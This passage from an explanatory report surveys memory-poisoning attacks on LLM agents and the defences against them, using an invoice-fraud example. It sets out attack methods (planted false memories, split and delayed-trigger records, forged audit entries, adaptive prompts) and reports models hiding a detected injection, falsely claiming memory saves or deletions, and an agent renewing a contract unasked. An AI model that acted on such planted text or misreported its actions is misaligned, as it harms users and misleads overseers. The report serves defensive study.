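A test that stopped after the first session would have missed many of the successful attacks. With the reworded text and A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal straight away in 19 per cent of sequences and in a later session in 71 per cent. With Graphiti, the figures were 4 per cent straight away and 30 per cent later.

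Results for one model don't carry over well to another. Yang and colleagues tested the reworded text on three more models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted text for every later task, but only 15 per cent of tasks went wrong, compared with 46 per cent with Luna. A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the most exposed, and Graphiti was the least exposed with all four models.

Graphiti's safety didn't seem to make it much less useful. Its agent completed 80 per cent of its legitimate tasks in the plain-text runs, the most of the five. In the runs with a long history, it correctly answered 70 per cent of questions about the old conversations, compared with 77 per cent for A-MEM. That difference might still matter to a company that needs its assistant to recall small details.

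### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the planted text can turn up in a later session. In persistence, the software retrieves an entry written during the session where the attack happened. In propagation, it retrieves a newer entry that has picked up the attacker's text.

Propagation happens because an agent records its own work. Suppose the invoice assistant retrieves the false bank details in March and pays the thief. When the session ends, the software records the payment and the account. In April the assistant may retrieve the original preference, the March record or both, and the March record looks like evidence that the company has paid this account before. MemoryDojo excludes retrieved memories from what it writes back, so that old entries aren't simply copied, but propagation still occurred in all five systems.

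With the plain text, between 18 and 40 per cent of the sessions that retrieved it, depending on the system, retrieved at least one entry newer than the originals. With the reworded text, that share rose to between 37 and 63 per cent. The agent also acted on the reworded text more often, and Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries in agreement can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The newer entries also make cleaning up harder, since deleting the original preference would leave the March record in place.

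The text also affected tasks in unrelated areas, though much less often. In the sequences that mixed all four areas, Letta's agent pursued the attacker's goal in 38 per cent of later tasks in the target area and 6 per cent of those in other areas. Graphiti's agent never did so outside the target area.

### What fifty harmless sessions change

An assistant that has been in use for a year has a fuller memory than one in a benchmark. To imitate this, Yang and colleagues loaded each system with an average of 48 ordinary conversations, about 500 messages, before the attack. They then reran the mixed sequences.

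| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the text, without and with history | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 47% → 31% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25% → 13% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% | 38% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32% → 22% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60% → 45% |

The attack weakened in every system when the store already held many more memories. The malicious text still reached the store about as often, but those memories competed with it for a place in the results. Letta had been the most affected system by share of tasks, but none of its tasks were affected in 124 runs with the fuller store. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories changed what Letta promoted to its core block.

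This should give the invoice company little reassurance. The benchmark's harmless conversations were general chat, such as a request for documentary recommendations, and its tasks covered four areas of work. The invoice assistant does only one job, so when a packaging invoice arrives, a line about the packaging supplier's bank account is likely to rank above almost anything else in memory. Even in the benchmark, Memora's agent followed the planted instruction at least once in 45 per cent of sequences.

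### Sleeper memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on six models behind well-known assistants. Two came from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), and the others were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All six now have successors. The researchers rebuilt each assistant's memory set-up as closely as they could, partly from leaked or inferred system prompts.

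The attack is called sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until a relevant request comes along. It starts when the user asks an ordinary question about a document that contains text designed to make the assistant save something false about the user. A test of the attack used one reusable text on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs the false memory was a preference, belief or personal detail, and in the other 200 it was something that would change what an agent does, such as where it sends files.

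When the models saved their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored the false preferences and beliefs 99.8 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored them 64.2 per cent of the time. Both stored memories aimed at an agent's actions less often, GPT-5.5 at 91.5 per cent and Claude at 6.5 per cent.

A separate memory manager usually lowered these rates. The manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so it could save a false memory only if the answer contained it. The rate for false preferences and beliefs fell to 75.0 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 13.6 per cent with Claude. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as the manager saved the false memory in 24 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 64 per cent.

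The researchers then planted false memories themselves and started new sessions, some on a related subject and some not. When a model selected which entries were relevant, it retrieved the false memories aimed at agents for 94 to 98 per cent of related requests and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. Similarity search retrieved them at least 98 per cent of the time, even for unrelated requests. Once a false memory was in context, agents acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of related tasks and 6 to 17 per cent of unrelated ones.

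Across all three stages combined, the attack succeeded on 60 to 66 per cent of related tasks for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Kimi, and on 3 per cent for Claude. The combined results leave out DeepSeek. Claude's advantage came almost entirely at the write stage. When the false memory was already there, Claude acted on it in 60 per cent of related tasks, so moving an existing memory store to a safer model may not solve the problem.

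Claude saved fewer false memories partly because of its set-up, which includes the system prompt, the memory tool and the way the software presents documents. When the researchers swapped set-ups, GPT-5.5 saved false memories 97 per cent of the time in the ChatGPT-style one and 3 per cent in the Claude-style one. Claude's rate rose from 36 per cent in its own set-up to 77 per cent in ChatGPT's.

Users often see no sign of a failed attempt to plant a false memory. When GPT-5.5 didn't save a false preference or belief, it openly refused in only 0.4 per cent of cases and nearly always answered the user's question without mentioning the attempt. Claude openly refused in 42 per cent of such cases. In at least one case, GPT-5.5 recognised in its private reasoning that a document contained an injection but didn't tell the user.

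### Telling the model not to save it

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four prompt-based defences. The first was a plain warning telling the model not to form memories from outside content. For the second, they used software to repeatedly rewrite that warning to counter evasive attacks. The third marked outside content as untrusted and added a strict reminder, and the fourth combined the marking with the plain warning. They then let the attack adapt to the defended prompt. The table shows how often the models still saved a false preference or belief.

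| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude | Gemini | Kimi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original attack) | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Plain warning | 93.2% | 90.4% | 6.6% | 0% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| Rewritten warning | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0% | 0% | 64.6% | 25.2% |
| Marking | 84.0% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.2% | 67.4% |
| Marking and plain warning | 26.4% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 56.4% |

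Almost any defence worked for Claude and Gemini. For the others, the best defence depended on the model, and the plain warning, which is what a busy company would probably write, did very little. Kimi's results show why it matters to test against an attacker who adapts. With the rewritten warning in place, the original attack succeeded 6.2 per cent of the time and the adapted one 64.6 per cent.

With either kind of warning, the models still saved memories when the user actually asked them to. Scanning documents before the assistant read them also helped somewhat, but the researchers didn't test deleting or correcting memories afterwards.

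The attack also worked on the real websites, in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. These results are good evidence that the laboratory copies were faithful, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because every case had already worked in the laboratory. Gemini sometimes replied that it had saved a memory when none appeared in the user's list, which is another reason for testers to check the memory and not the reply.

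### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence of memory poisoning in ordinary use is of companies using it for marketing. Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a recommendation in the memory of the reader's assistant (Microsoft, 2026).

The instructions usually arrived through a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which requests a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future conversations. A few prompts inserted whole passages of advertising copy. Several of the sites gave health or financial advice, and one company sold security products. Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft traced the practice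 to free tools that marketers can add to a website about as easily as any other plug-in.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many memories changed, so its count does not show how many assistants now favour a particular crypto site. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had previously reported in its own Copilot. Dash and colleagues also cite earlier cases that security researchers reported, involving Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock platform.

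The buttons get around one of the better defences in the sleeper study, which is to mark outside content as untrusted. That helps when the attack is in a document, but the buttons put their text in the box where the user types, so the assistant would probably treat it as the user's own request.

Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may extend that trust to comments strangers post there. The invoice company could have a similar but less obvious problem even without a thief. If a genuine supplier puts such a button in its emails and a clerk clicks it, the assistant may start recommending that supplier, and the memory entry will look like the clerk's own opinion.

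## How can malicious memory be found and removed?

Finding the false bank details in the assistant's memory usually requires evidence from outside the entry, such as a record of its origin, an older copy of the memory or a phone call to the supplier. Removing them is also difficult because the assistant may have copied the details into newer entries, and a careless clean-up can destroy notes the company needs.

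### Checks before writing

A program or a second model can read each entry before the agent stores it and reject suspicious ones. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how well this works in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company. Aegis checks for malformed entries, then passwords and personal data, then known injection phrases. A language model also judges entries from untrusted sources.

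With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Aegis caught 83 per cent of injections of the kind that hide in tool results. It wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless sentences containing words that are typical of attacks. Two off-the-shelf detectors flagged 43 per cent of those sentences and caught only 66 per cent of the injections. (Haiku on its own, without the rest of Aegis, caught 93 per cent with the same 3.5 per cent of false alarms.)

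Karunanidhi then tried plain false statements in a standard test where an assistant answers questions from long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer in ordinary language. If the user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, the planted exchange gave the number as 15. Aegis refused none of the 360 exchanges. They made up about 1.2 per cent of the memory, and the share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

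The thief can do the same. A scanner would need a record of the supplier's real bank to detect anything wrong with "The packaging supplier has moved to a new bank".

A check can catch more if it compares the new entry with trusted ones already in the store. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested a consistency check that gives each new entry a risk score:

risk = 0.45 × word overlap with a trusted entry + 0.35 × conflicting detail + 0.20 × update language

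A conflicting detail is something like a different email address or web domain, and update language means words like "replace" or "switch". The check rejects anything that scores above 0.58. If it also counted bank accounts as details, the thief's sentence would score 0.55 before any overlap with the old record, and a few shared words would get it rejected. The same would happen to a genuine notice from a supplier that has changed banks.

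### Entries that are harmless alone

MemPoison contains 1,227 cases of three kinds. In 353, a single false record causes the harm. In 253, the attacker splits the message across several records that each look plausible. In the other 621, a record has no effect until a particular situation comes up.

For the invoice assistant, a split attack might be three emails over a month. The first mentions that the packaging supplier now has two accounts, the second says the newer account clears payments faster, and the third gives the newer account's number. Each could be true, so a checker that reads them one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. The assistant combines them when it next chooses which account to pay. A delayed attack might be a note, received in March, that the year-end settlement goes to a separate account. The note has no effect until December, so the checker has to judge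 it without seeing the December request.

Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models and three memory designs. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, as a percentage.

| Defence | All cases | One false record | Split across records | Delayed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
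| Filter for unusual entries | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Consistency check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Language model judging each entry | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Consistency check, unusual-entry filter and source ranking together | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check stopped nearly all attacks that used a single record, but more than a quarter of delayed attacks still worked. Even the best combination let through about one attack in nine.

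The effect on honest users is less clear from these tests. Accuracy on ordinary tasks barely moved, from 94.4 per cent with no defence to 93.8 per cent with the combination. But the consistency check and the unusual-entry filter let all the background records straight in, so those runs don't measure how often they would refuse a genuine update. The researchers tuned the adjustable filters to keep about 85 per cent of genuine entries in a separate sample, which suggests the filters would reject roughly one in seven. Refusing every new entry cut the attacks to 3.7 per cent, but the agents then answered only 2.2 per cent of questions that depended on new information correctly.

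### Recording where an entry came from

A provenance label records the channel an entry arrived by, the session and the time. Software can attach it without judging whether the entry is true. If the false bank details carry the label "email from outside the company", a clerk can find them, even when nobody suspects fraud, by listing every payment detail with that label and checking each one against the approved suppliers.

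The label is reliable only if the software that writes it identifies the source correctly. Text from a "Summarize with AI" button, for example, would probably get the label "user". In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted entries marked as the agent's own verified work, and a simple provenance check accepted them.

Summaries are a bigger problem because they can hide where a memory came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own observation. A digital signature doesn't help, because the agent really did write the note.

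*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by also recording which older entries each new one came from. Each link has a weight for how strongly the old entry influenced the new one, and if the weight is above a threshold, the new entry inherits the old one's "untrusted" label. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, software checks the entries that led to it and blocks the action if they trace back to an untrusted source. The assistant could still use an untrusted email from a supplier to answer a question about delivery dates.

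In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. In a two-session test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex sent an unauthorised email in five of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16 per cent. In six banking tasks with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned, the attack worked every time without MemLineage and never with it. MemLineage's checks take less than a millisecond.

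The loss in usefulness depends on how detailed the software's checks are. A rule that blocked every sensitive action whenever untrusted text was present prevented the completion of all 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Checking each detail separately, and replacing an attacker's account number with the one from a trusted bill where possible, allowed nine of the 13 to be completed.

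The weights are a weak point. Suppose a model estimates them and its confidence falls with each rewriting, so that the weight of link *k* is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k* − 1). The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the entry loses its label at the fifth rewriting and counts as trusted. MemLineage also failed when the agent saved a note without declaring its source. A stricter setting closed both gaps by lowering the threshold and refusing sensitive actions based on any memory with no recorded parent. So far only Ouyang and Hou have tested MemLineage, mostly with scripted attacks.

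Supplier emails come from outside the invoice company, so bank details learned from them should never be used to authorise a payment, however many times those details have been summarised.

### Ranking memories by source

A gentler option is to store everything but rank untrusted entries lower when the agent searches its memory. Leaving out some smaller terms, Aegis uses this score:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust

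An untrusted entry has a trust score of 0, and one from the user's own conversations has a score of 0.7. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one when its lead in similarity exceeds 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ, where *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the weights for trust and similarity. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, that margin is 0.175. The planted exchanges in Karunanidhi's test reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32. Accuracy with the defence was 31.7 per cent, barely above the 30 per cent without it.

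Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5 per cent. Karunanidhi then ran a test with no attack, in which the entries holding the correct answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 85.8 to 4.2 per cent because the search never returned any of those entries.

That would badly damage the invoice assistant, which got most of its supplier information from the suppliers' emails. A low trust weight leaves the thief's line at the top of the search results, while a high one also stops the assistant from finding useful entries, such as who gives a discount for early payment. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of search results that untrusted entries can fill, but hasn't built or tested such a cap.

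Source ranking did better against MemPoison's split attacks, cutting them from 51.7 to 17.0 per cent. That makes sense, because a split attack usually works only if the search returns all its pieces together, so pushing one piece down the list is enough to break it.

### A separate log of what really happened

Some false memories are about the agent's own work. For example, if the company requires a phone call to the supplier before the assistant accepts new bank details, the thief could plant a note that someone has already made the call. Karamchandani and colleagues studied this kind of forgery and built a defence, SENTINEL, that checks each new entry for signs of it, such as references to a long run of earlier successes. In their tests, it cut the attack's success rate from as much as 100 per cent to as little as 0, with no false alarms on 326 genuine records.

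In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) rebuilt SENTINEL's main component and got much worse results. Reworded forgeries worked in all 300 trials with GPT-4o. A language model that had the list of warning signs wrote a note that got past the filter on its first try. The filter also blocked 33 to 50 per cent of legitimate operations. Some of the genuine notes in their tests were written like audit logs, which resemble the forgeries, so their false-alarm figure isn't directly comparable with the original one.

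Their alternative is to check a separate log instead of the memory's wording. Trusted software keeps the log and adds a line only when a safety step has actually run. Each line includes a code computed from its contents, the previous line's code and a secret key, so an attacker without the key can't alter or insert a line unnoticed. If the agent tries to skip the phone call because its memory contains a note about one, the software checks the log and requires the call if it isn't there.

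In tests on three models, none of 1,440 forgery attempts worked, and the log never blocked a step that had really happened. Only Rahman and Kim have tested it, and it protects only the decisions that somebody has connected to it. If the company has no rule about phoning suppliers, the log does nothing about the false account.

### Comparing snapshots

The company can copy the assistant's entire memory every night and have software list what changed. The morning after the thief's email, the list would include a new account number for the packaging supplier. A clerk can check that number against the approved list in a minute. Unlike a check made before an entry is saved, the nightly comparison also shows entries that the agent has altered or deleted.

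What to copy depends on the memory system. *MemSecBench*, a benchmark by Chen, Xie and colleagues (July 2026), had to save different data for each system it tested. For OpenClaw, this meant copying its text files. Mem0-Graph keeps separate records for memories and for the people and companies in them, with links between the two. A-MEM can change the links and descriptions of older notes when it adds a new one, so a single email may produce several changes.

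A comparison shows that an entry is new but not that it is false. It also won't flag the thief's line if that line was already there when the company took its first snapshot. The pieces of a split attack would appear on different nights, each looking like routine news about a supplier, so it is worth occasionally comparing today's memory with a snapshot from several months ago.

### Replaying tasks on a copy

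The company can also find a bad entry by watching how it affects the agent. It loads a copy of the stored memory into its test assistant and gives the assistant one ordinary invoice from each supplier. If the assistant tries to pay the packaging supplier at an unknown account, something in the memory is probably wrong. Running the same invoices with an older snapshot of the memory helps rule out other causes.

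Testers can find the entry responsible by removing one of the retrieved memories and running the task again. Gao and colleagues did this with the records they had planted. When a single false record had caused a wrong answer, removing it restored the correct answer in 95.7 per cent of cases. When the attack was split across several records, removing all of them did so in 88.9 per cent.

Removing entries one at a time can fail if the agent has made copies of the malicious one, such as the record of the March payment to the thief. Testers then have to try removing pairs, and 20 retrieved entries make 190 pairs. Testing that many is practical for one suspicious payment but not for every invoice every night. Once testers know the thief's account number, searching the store for it would be quicker.

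The replay also has to go all the way to the payment. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested whether models would follow a stored instruction to copy emails to an outsider. When the later task asked only for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked anything in 40 runs each. When a follow-up test asked them to send the email, they leaked it in 20, 5 and 6 out of 20 runs, respectively. A tester who stopped at the draft would have passed all three. For the same reason, the test invoices should include rare events such as the year-end settlement.

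DREAM, a system described in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), automates part of this by probing the memory with weak cues. It then weakens the entries that look poisoned instead of deleting them, to try to preserve the useful ones around them. The paper reports that agents completed 93 per cent of their tasks when other agents were feeding them malicious information.

### Quarantine

A company that suspects a memory entry is malicious but isn't sure can move it somewhere the agent can't retrieve it. Investigators keep the evidence and can restore the entry if it turns out to be genuine. This is probably the best way to handle suppliers who really do change banks. The software holds every new account number until a clerk confirms it by calling the supplier on the phone number already on file. This check depends on someone making the call, and it won't catch a false entry that doesn't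 look like a payment detail.

A-MemGuard tries to identify malicious memories automatically. It works out what each retrieved memory would lead the agent to do, compares the results and treats outliers as suspect. It also keeps a second memory of lessons from past anomalies, which the agent consults before acting. The version built for *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark of memory poisoning, quarantines a record if its divergence score is above 0.5.

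The comparison works only if most of the records are trustworthy. It can't run on a single record, and the assistant may have only one note about the packaging supplier's bank. If the false preference and the March payment are both in memory, they can outnumber the record of the genuine account. Karamchandani and colleagues defeated A-MemGuard this way, by adding forged entries that cited one another until they were the majority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped more than 95 per cent of attacks while reducing throughput by about 15 per cent. Those figures are second-hand and don't cover attackers who try to make their own entries the majority.

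### Rollback

Rollback means restoring the memory to a snapshot from before the attack. It removes the false preference and every copy the agent has made since, including copies nobody has found. It also removes everything genuine the agent has learned since then. Going back three months to remove one line could erase dozens of the company's real updates.

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo the work it did using the poisoned version. In an example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had to name a button on a web page, and three poisoned memories held the same wrong answer. Deleting all three didn't fix the answer, and a complete reset produced a different wrong one because the agent also lost useful context. The agent recovered only when software also reran the steps that had relied on the false memories. For the invoice company, that means checking every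 payment the assistant queued while the false details were in its memory.

Defenders also have to remove the source of a malicious memory. When Leong took away the tool that some agents used to recall stored facts, the attack failed on eight of nine models. But in a separate test, three models rebuilt the instruction from its source document, and the attack worked between 32.5 and 97.5 per cent of the time. If the thief's email is still in the mailbox, the assistant could read it next month and save the details again.

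PurgeBench, which the team behind *memorywire* (2026) developed, scores clean-ups on all of this at once. It plants 30 malicious entries and then measures the share removed (*ER*), the share of usefulness kept (*UR*) and how well the memory resists the return of the bad entries (*RR*):

score = [2 × *ER* × *UR* / (*ER* + *UR*)] × *RR*

On the benchmark, a clean-up that removes 90 per cent of the bad entries, keeps 60 per cent of the usefulness and scores 0.9 for resistance gets about 0.65, which is the harmonic mean of the first two figures (0.72) multiplied by the third. Doing nothing or wiping the memory scores zero. Scanning for suspicious content scored 0.036. Provenance and rollback worked best, though the same team built the benchmark and the system with the provenance labels.

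### MemSecBench

The fullest evidence on repair comes from MemSecBench, which has 310 cases based on 48 realistic settings in coding and science, daily life and office work. In one, similar to the invoice assistant's situation, a supplier's document gives temporary payment instructions valid until June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the date, and in July it pays an account that is no longer in use.

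Each case has three stages. First, the agent encounters the malicious content during a task and may save it. Second, the agent gets an ordinary request in a new session, and the researchers check whether it retrieves the content, acts on it and causes a specific harm. The third stage, repair, starts from a separate copy of the poisoned memory. The agent gets a neutral request to check its memory against reliable files and correct anything unsafe, without being told which entry is bad.

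Chen and colleagues ran all 310 cases on 24 configurations, which combined two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. These are the averages:

| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The memory accepted a new entry | 91.1% of all cases |
| The malicious content persisted | 84.2% |
| The later session retrieved it | 76.1% |
| The agent acted on it | 53.7% |
| The full attack chain succeeded | 50.3% |
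| The repair removed the malicious content | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| The repair kept every required good entry | 62.5% |
| The repair did both | 56.1% |

The write task in the published example tells the agent to save the dangerous rule, so the 84.2 per cent figure does not estimate how often a stray email would get into memory. The later stages are better evidence because they show what happens once an entry is in memory. Of the cases where the content persisted, 59.6 per cent ended in harm.

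Selective repair means removing or neutralising the bad entry while keeping every good entry that the case requires. In about 30 per cent of poisoned cases, the agent got rid of the malicious content but lost something it should have kept. For example, if the invoice assistant deleted everything it knew about the packaging supplier, it would stop paying the thief but also forget the early-payment discount. In about 6 per cent of cases, the agent kept the good entries but left the bad one, and in about 7 per cent it failed at both.

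This is one reason a deletion doesn't prove that the memory is repaired. The agent may also report a deletion that didn't work, or delete one copy and leave the same rule elsewhere in different words. Chen and colleagues compared the stored contents before and after, and gave no credit for delete commands or the agent's own account.

Results varied enormously between configurations. The table gives the rate of selective repair with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5, in that order.

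| Memory system | In OpenClaw | In Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program's own | 46.3% / 70.2% / 87.5% | 37.1% / 47.3% / 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 35.1% / 65.2% / 86.0% | 31.8% / 60.0% / 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8% / 55.7% / 86.7% | 32.2% / 55.2% / 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 87.6% / 89.4% / 93.3% | 21.2% / 48.9% / 24.0% |

A-MEM was the easiest memory to repair in OpenClaw and, with two of the three models, the hardest in Hermes. The full attack's success rate also varied, from 33.9 to 64.5 per cent, and a configuration that did well on one measure didn't necessarily do well on the other. With GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, switching from the built-in memory to Mem0-Graph cut the attack's success rate from 57.1 to 41.0 per cent but left ease of repair almost unchanged. A company therefore has to test the combination it uses, because it can't choose a safe memory system from a ranking.

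Small differences in the table don't mean much, because MemSecBench ran each case only once per configuration. A model also judged most of the outcomes, and it agreed with one human reviewer 90.6 per cent of the time and with another 91.8 per cent. The 56.1 per cent measures how well agents clean up their own memory. A person with provenance labels and an old snapshot should do better, but MemSecBench didn't test that.

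### Privacy, shared memory and how long to keep history

Every method that examines past memory needs old copies of it, and those copies contain personal information. The invoice assistant's snapshots might include a sole trader's home address or a clerk's remarks about a difficult customer. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where traces of a deleted memory can remain, including raw conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records. Someone who asks the company to delete their data will want it removed from all of these places, but an investigator searching them for the thief's account number may need to keep the same records.

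One compromise is to delete the text after a while and keep only its source, date and digital fingerprint. The remaining record is enough to show that an outsider's email led to a particular note, but not to restore the note or see what it said. MemLineage's log already uses fingerprints of entries.

Shared memory adds to both problems. If the purchasing assistant uses the same supplier notes as the invoice assistant, a false entry can mislead both, and each may write its own copies, so cleaning up one agent's notes is not enough. The company also needs to decide who can delete a shared entry, because purchasing may rely on a line that looks wrong to the accounts department. An inspector who can read the whole store will also see notes that other teams thought were private.

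Snapshots need to be kept for longer than a false entry can sit in memory before it causes harm. If the thief plants a note in March about the year-end settlement and the company keeps snapshots for 30 days, every remaining copy will contain the note by the time the payment goes wrong in December. An assistant with yearly tasks needs at least one clean copy more than a year old. Keeping nightly snapshots for a month and monthly ones for about 15 months would provide that with around 45 copies, but it would also mean holding some people's information for longer than they might expect.

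## How far can restricting an agent's tools limit the damage?

Testing may miss the email that plants the false bank details, and a clean-up may leave a copy of them behind. Whether the thief then gets the £4,800 depends on what the payment tool allows.

### Least privilege for an agent

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its present task needs. Companies have applied it to staff and ordinary software for decades, but it is harder to apply to an agent because nobody decides in advance which tools the agent will call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, has an example similar to the invoice assistant. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The company never asked the agent to enter into a contract, but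 a spending limit alone wouldn't catch this because the vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits.

Ordinary software outside the model has to check each call before it runs, comparing the tool, the payee and the amount with what the task allows. OpenAI recommends putting this check as close as possible to the effect it limits. A £10,000 limit in the payment service, for example, also applies to anyone who uses the assistant's access to call the service directly.

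That access usually takes the form of a credential, such as a password or an access token, which a program presents to another system. Giving an agent one long-lived key to everything is convenient, but anyone who stole the key would get all of that access. OpenAI advises issuing short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one system, and keeping them out of the model's context. For the invoice assistant, trusted software could issue a token that lasts ten minutes and allows one payment of £4,800 to the packaging supplier. Anyone who stole the token could make only that payment. Short lifetimes also help in an incident, because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel a token that another service already holds.

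Reading and writing need separate permissions. One connection to an email service may allow an agent to search, delete and send mail, but these actions carry different risks. A read-only connector may also gain a write action in an update, so OpenAI suggests keeping new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them.

The company can also block every network address except the ones the assistant needs to reach, which are those of the model, the mailbox and the payment service. An injected instruction to upload the supplier list to a stranger's server would then fail, although the assistant could still leak the list by email if it can send messages.

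OpenAI offers a useful measure of the possible damage, the "maximum completed effect", which is the worst outcome an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. If an assistant can make twenty payments of up to £10,000 each before anyone looks at the account, its maximum completed effect is £200,000.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test for the most dangerous combinations of access. Until prompt injections can be reliably detected and refused, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world.

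The combination matters because an attacker needs all three. The attacker's text has to reach the model, and the model has to be able to access something valuable and then send it out or act on it. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, runs in a test environment with no real data, or can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

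The invoice assistant has all three properties. It reads email from anyone, it can reach the company's bank account, and it can pay. Meta's rule is that such an agent should not work on its own and needs at least human approval or some other reliable check. Taking away any one property would also satisfy the rule:

| Property removed | What the company would change | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
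| Untrustworthy input | The assistant handles only invoices that staff have already checked | Most of the labour it was meant to save |
| Sensitive access | It works on a copy with invented suppliers and no real bank account | Its whole purpose |
| Power to act | It drafts payments and a clerk sends them | Some speed |

The last option is the cheapest, and it is where Microsoft's Payables Agent currently stops.

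An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet, and its outside communication is permanently switched off when it gets access to internal systems.

Persistent memory complicates the rule, because Meta treats a new session as a clean start. Suppose the invoice assistant reads email in one session and makes payments in another, where it sees no email. Each session has only two of the properties. But if the first session saves the thief's bank account as a supplier preference and the second retrieves it, the thief's text has reached the session that can make payments. The company has to treat memories that came from outside email as untrustworthy input, which it can do only if it has recorded where each memory came from.

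The rule also doesn't protect against an employee who jailbreaks the assistant, unless the company treats input from its staff as untrustworthy. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

### CaMeL, a design that enforces the limits

The Rule of Two removes abilities from an agent, whereas CaMeL is designed to keep them and remove the attacker's influence over how the agent uses them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works.

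Suppose a clerk tells the assistant to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice to the account on file. One model, called the privileged model, receives this request and a description of the available tools, but never sees the email containing the invoice. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the account in the supplier records, and pay. The program gets the amount by calling a second model, called the quarantined model, which reads the email and returns the amount but has no tools of its own. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and passes results between steps without showing them to the privileged model.

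The thief's hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't pay anyone. The program's steps are already set, and nothing in the email can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls can follow only a plan that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data may decide which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

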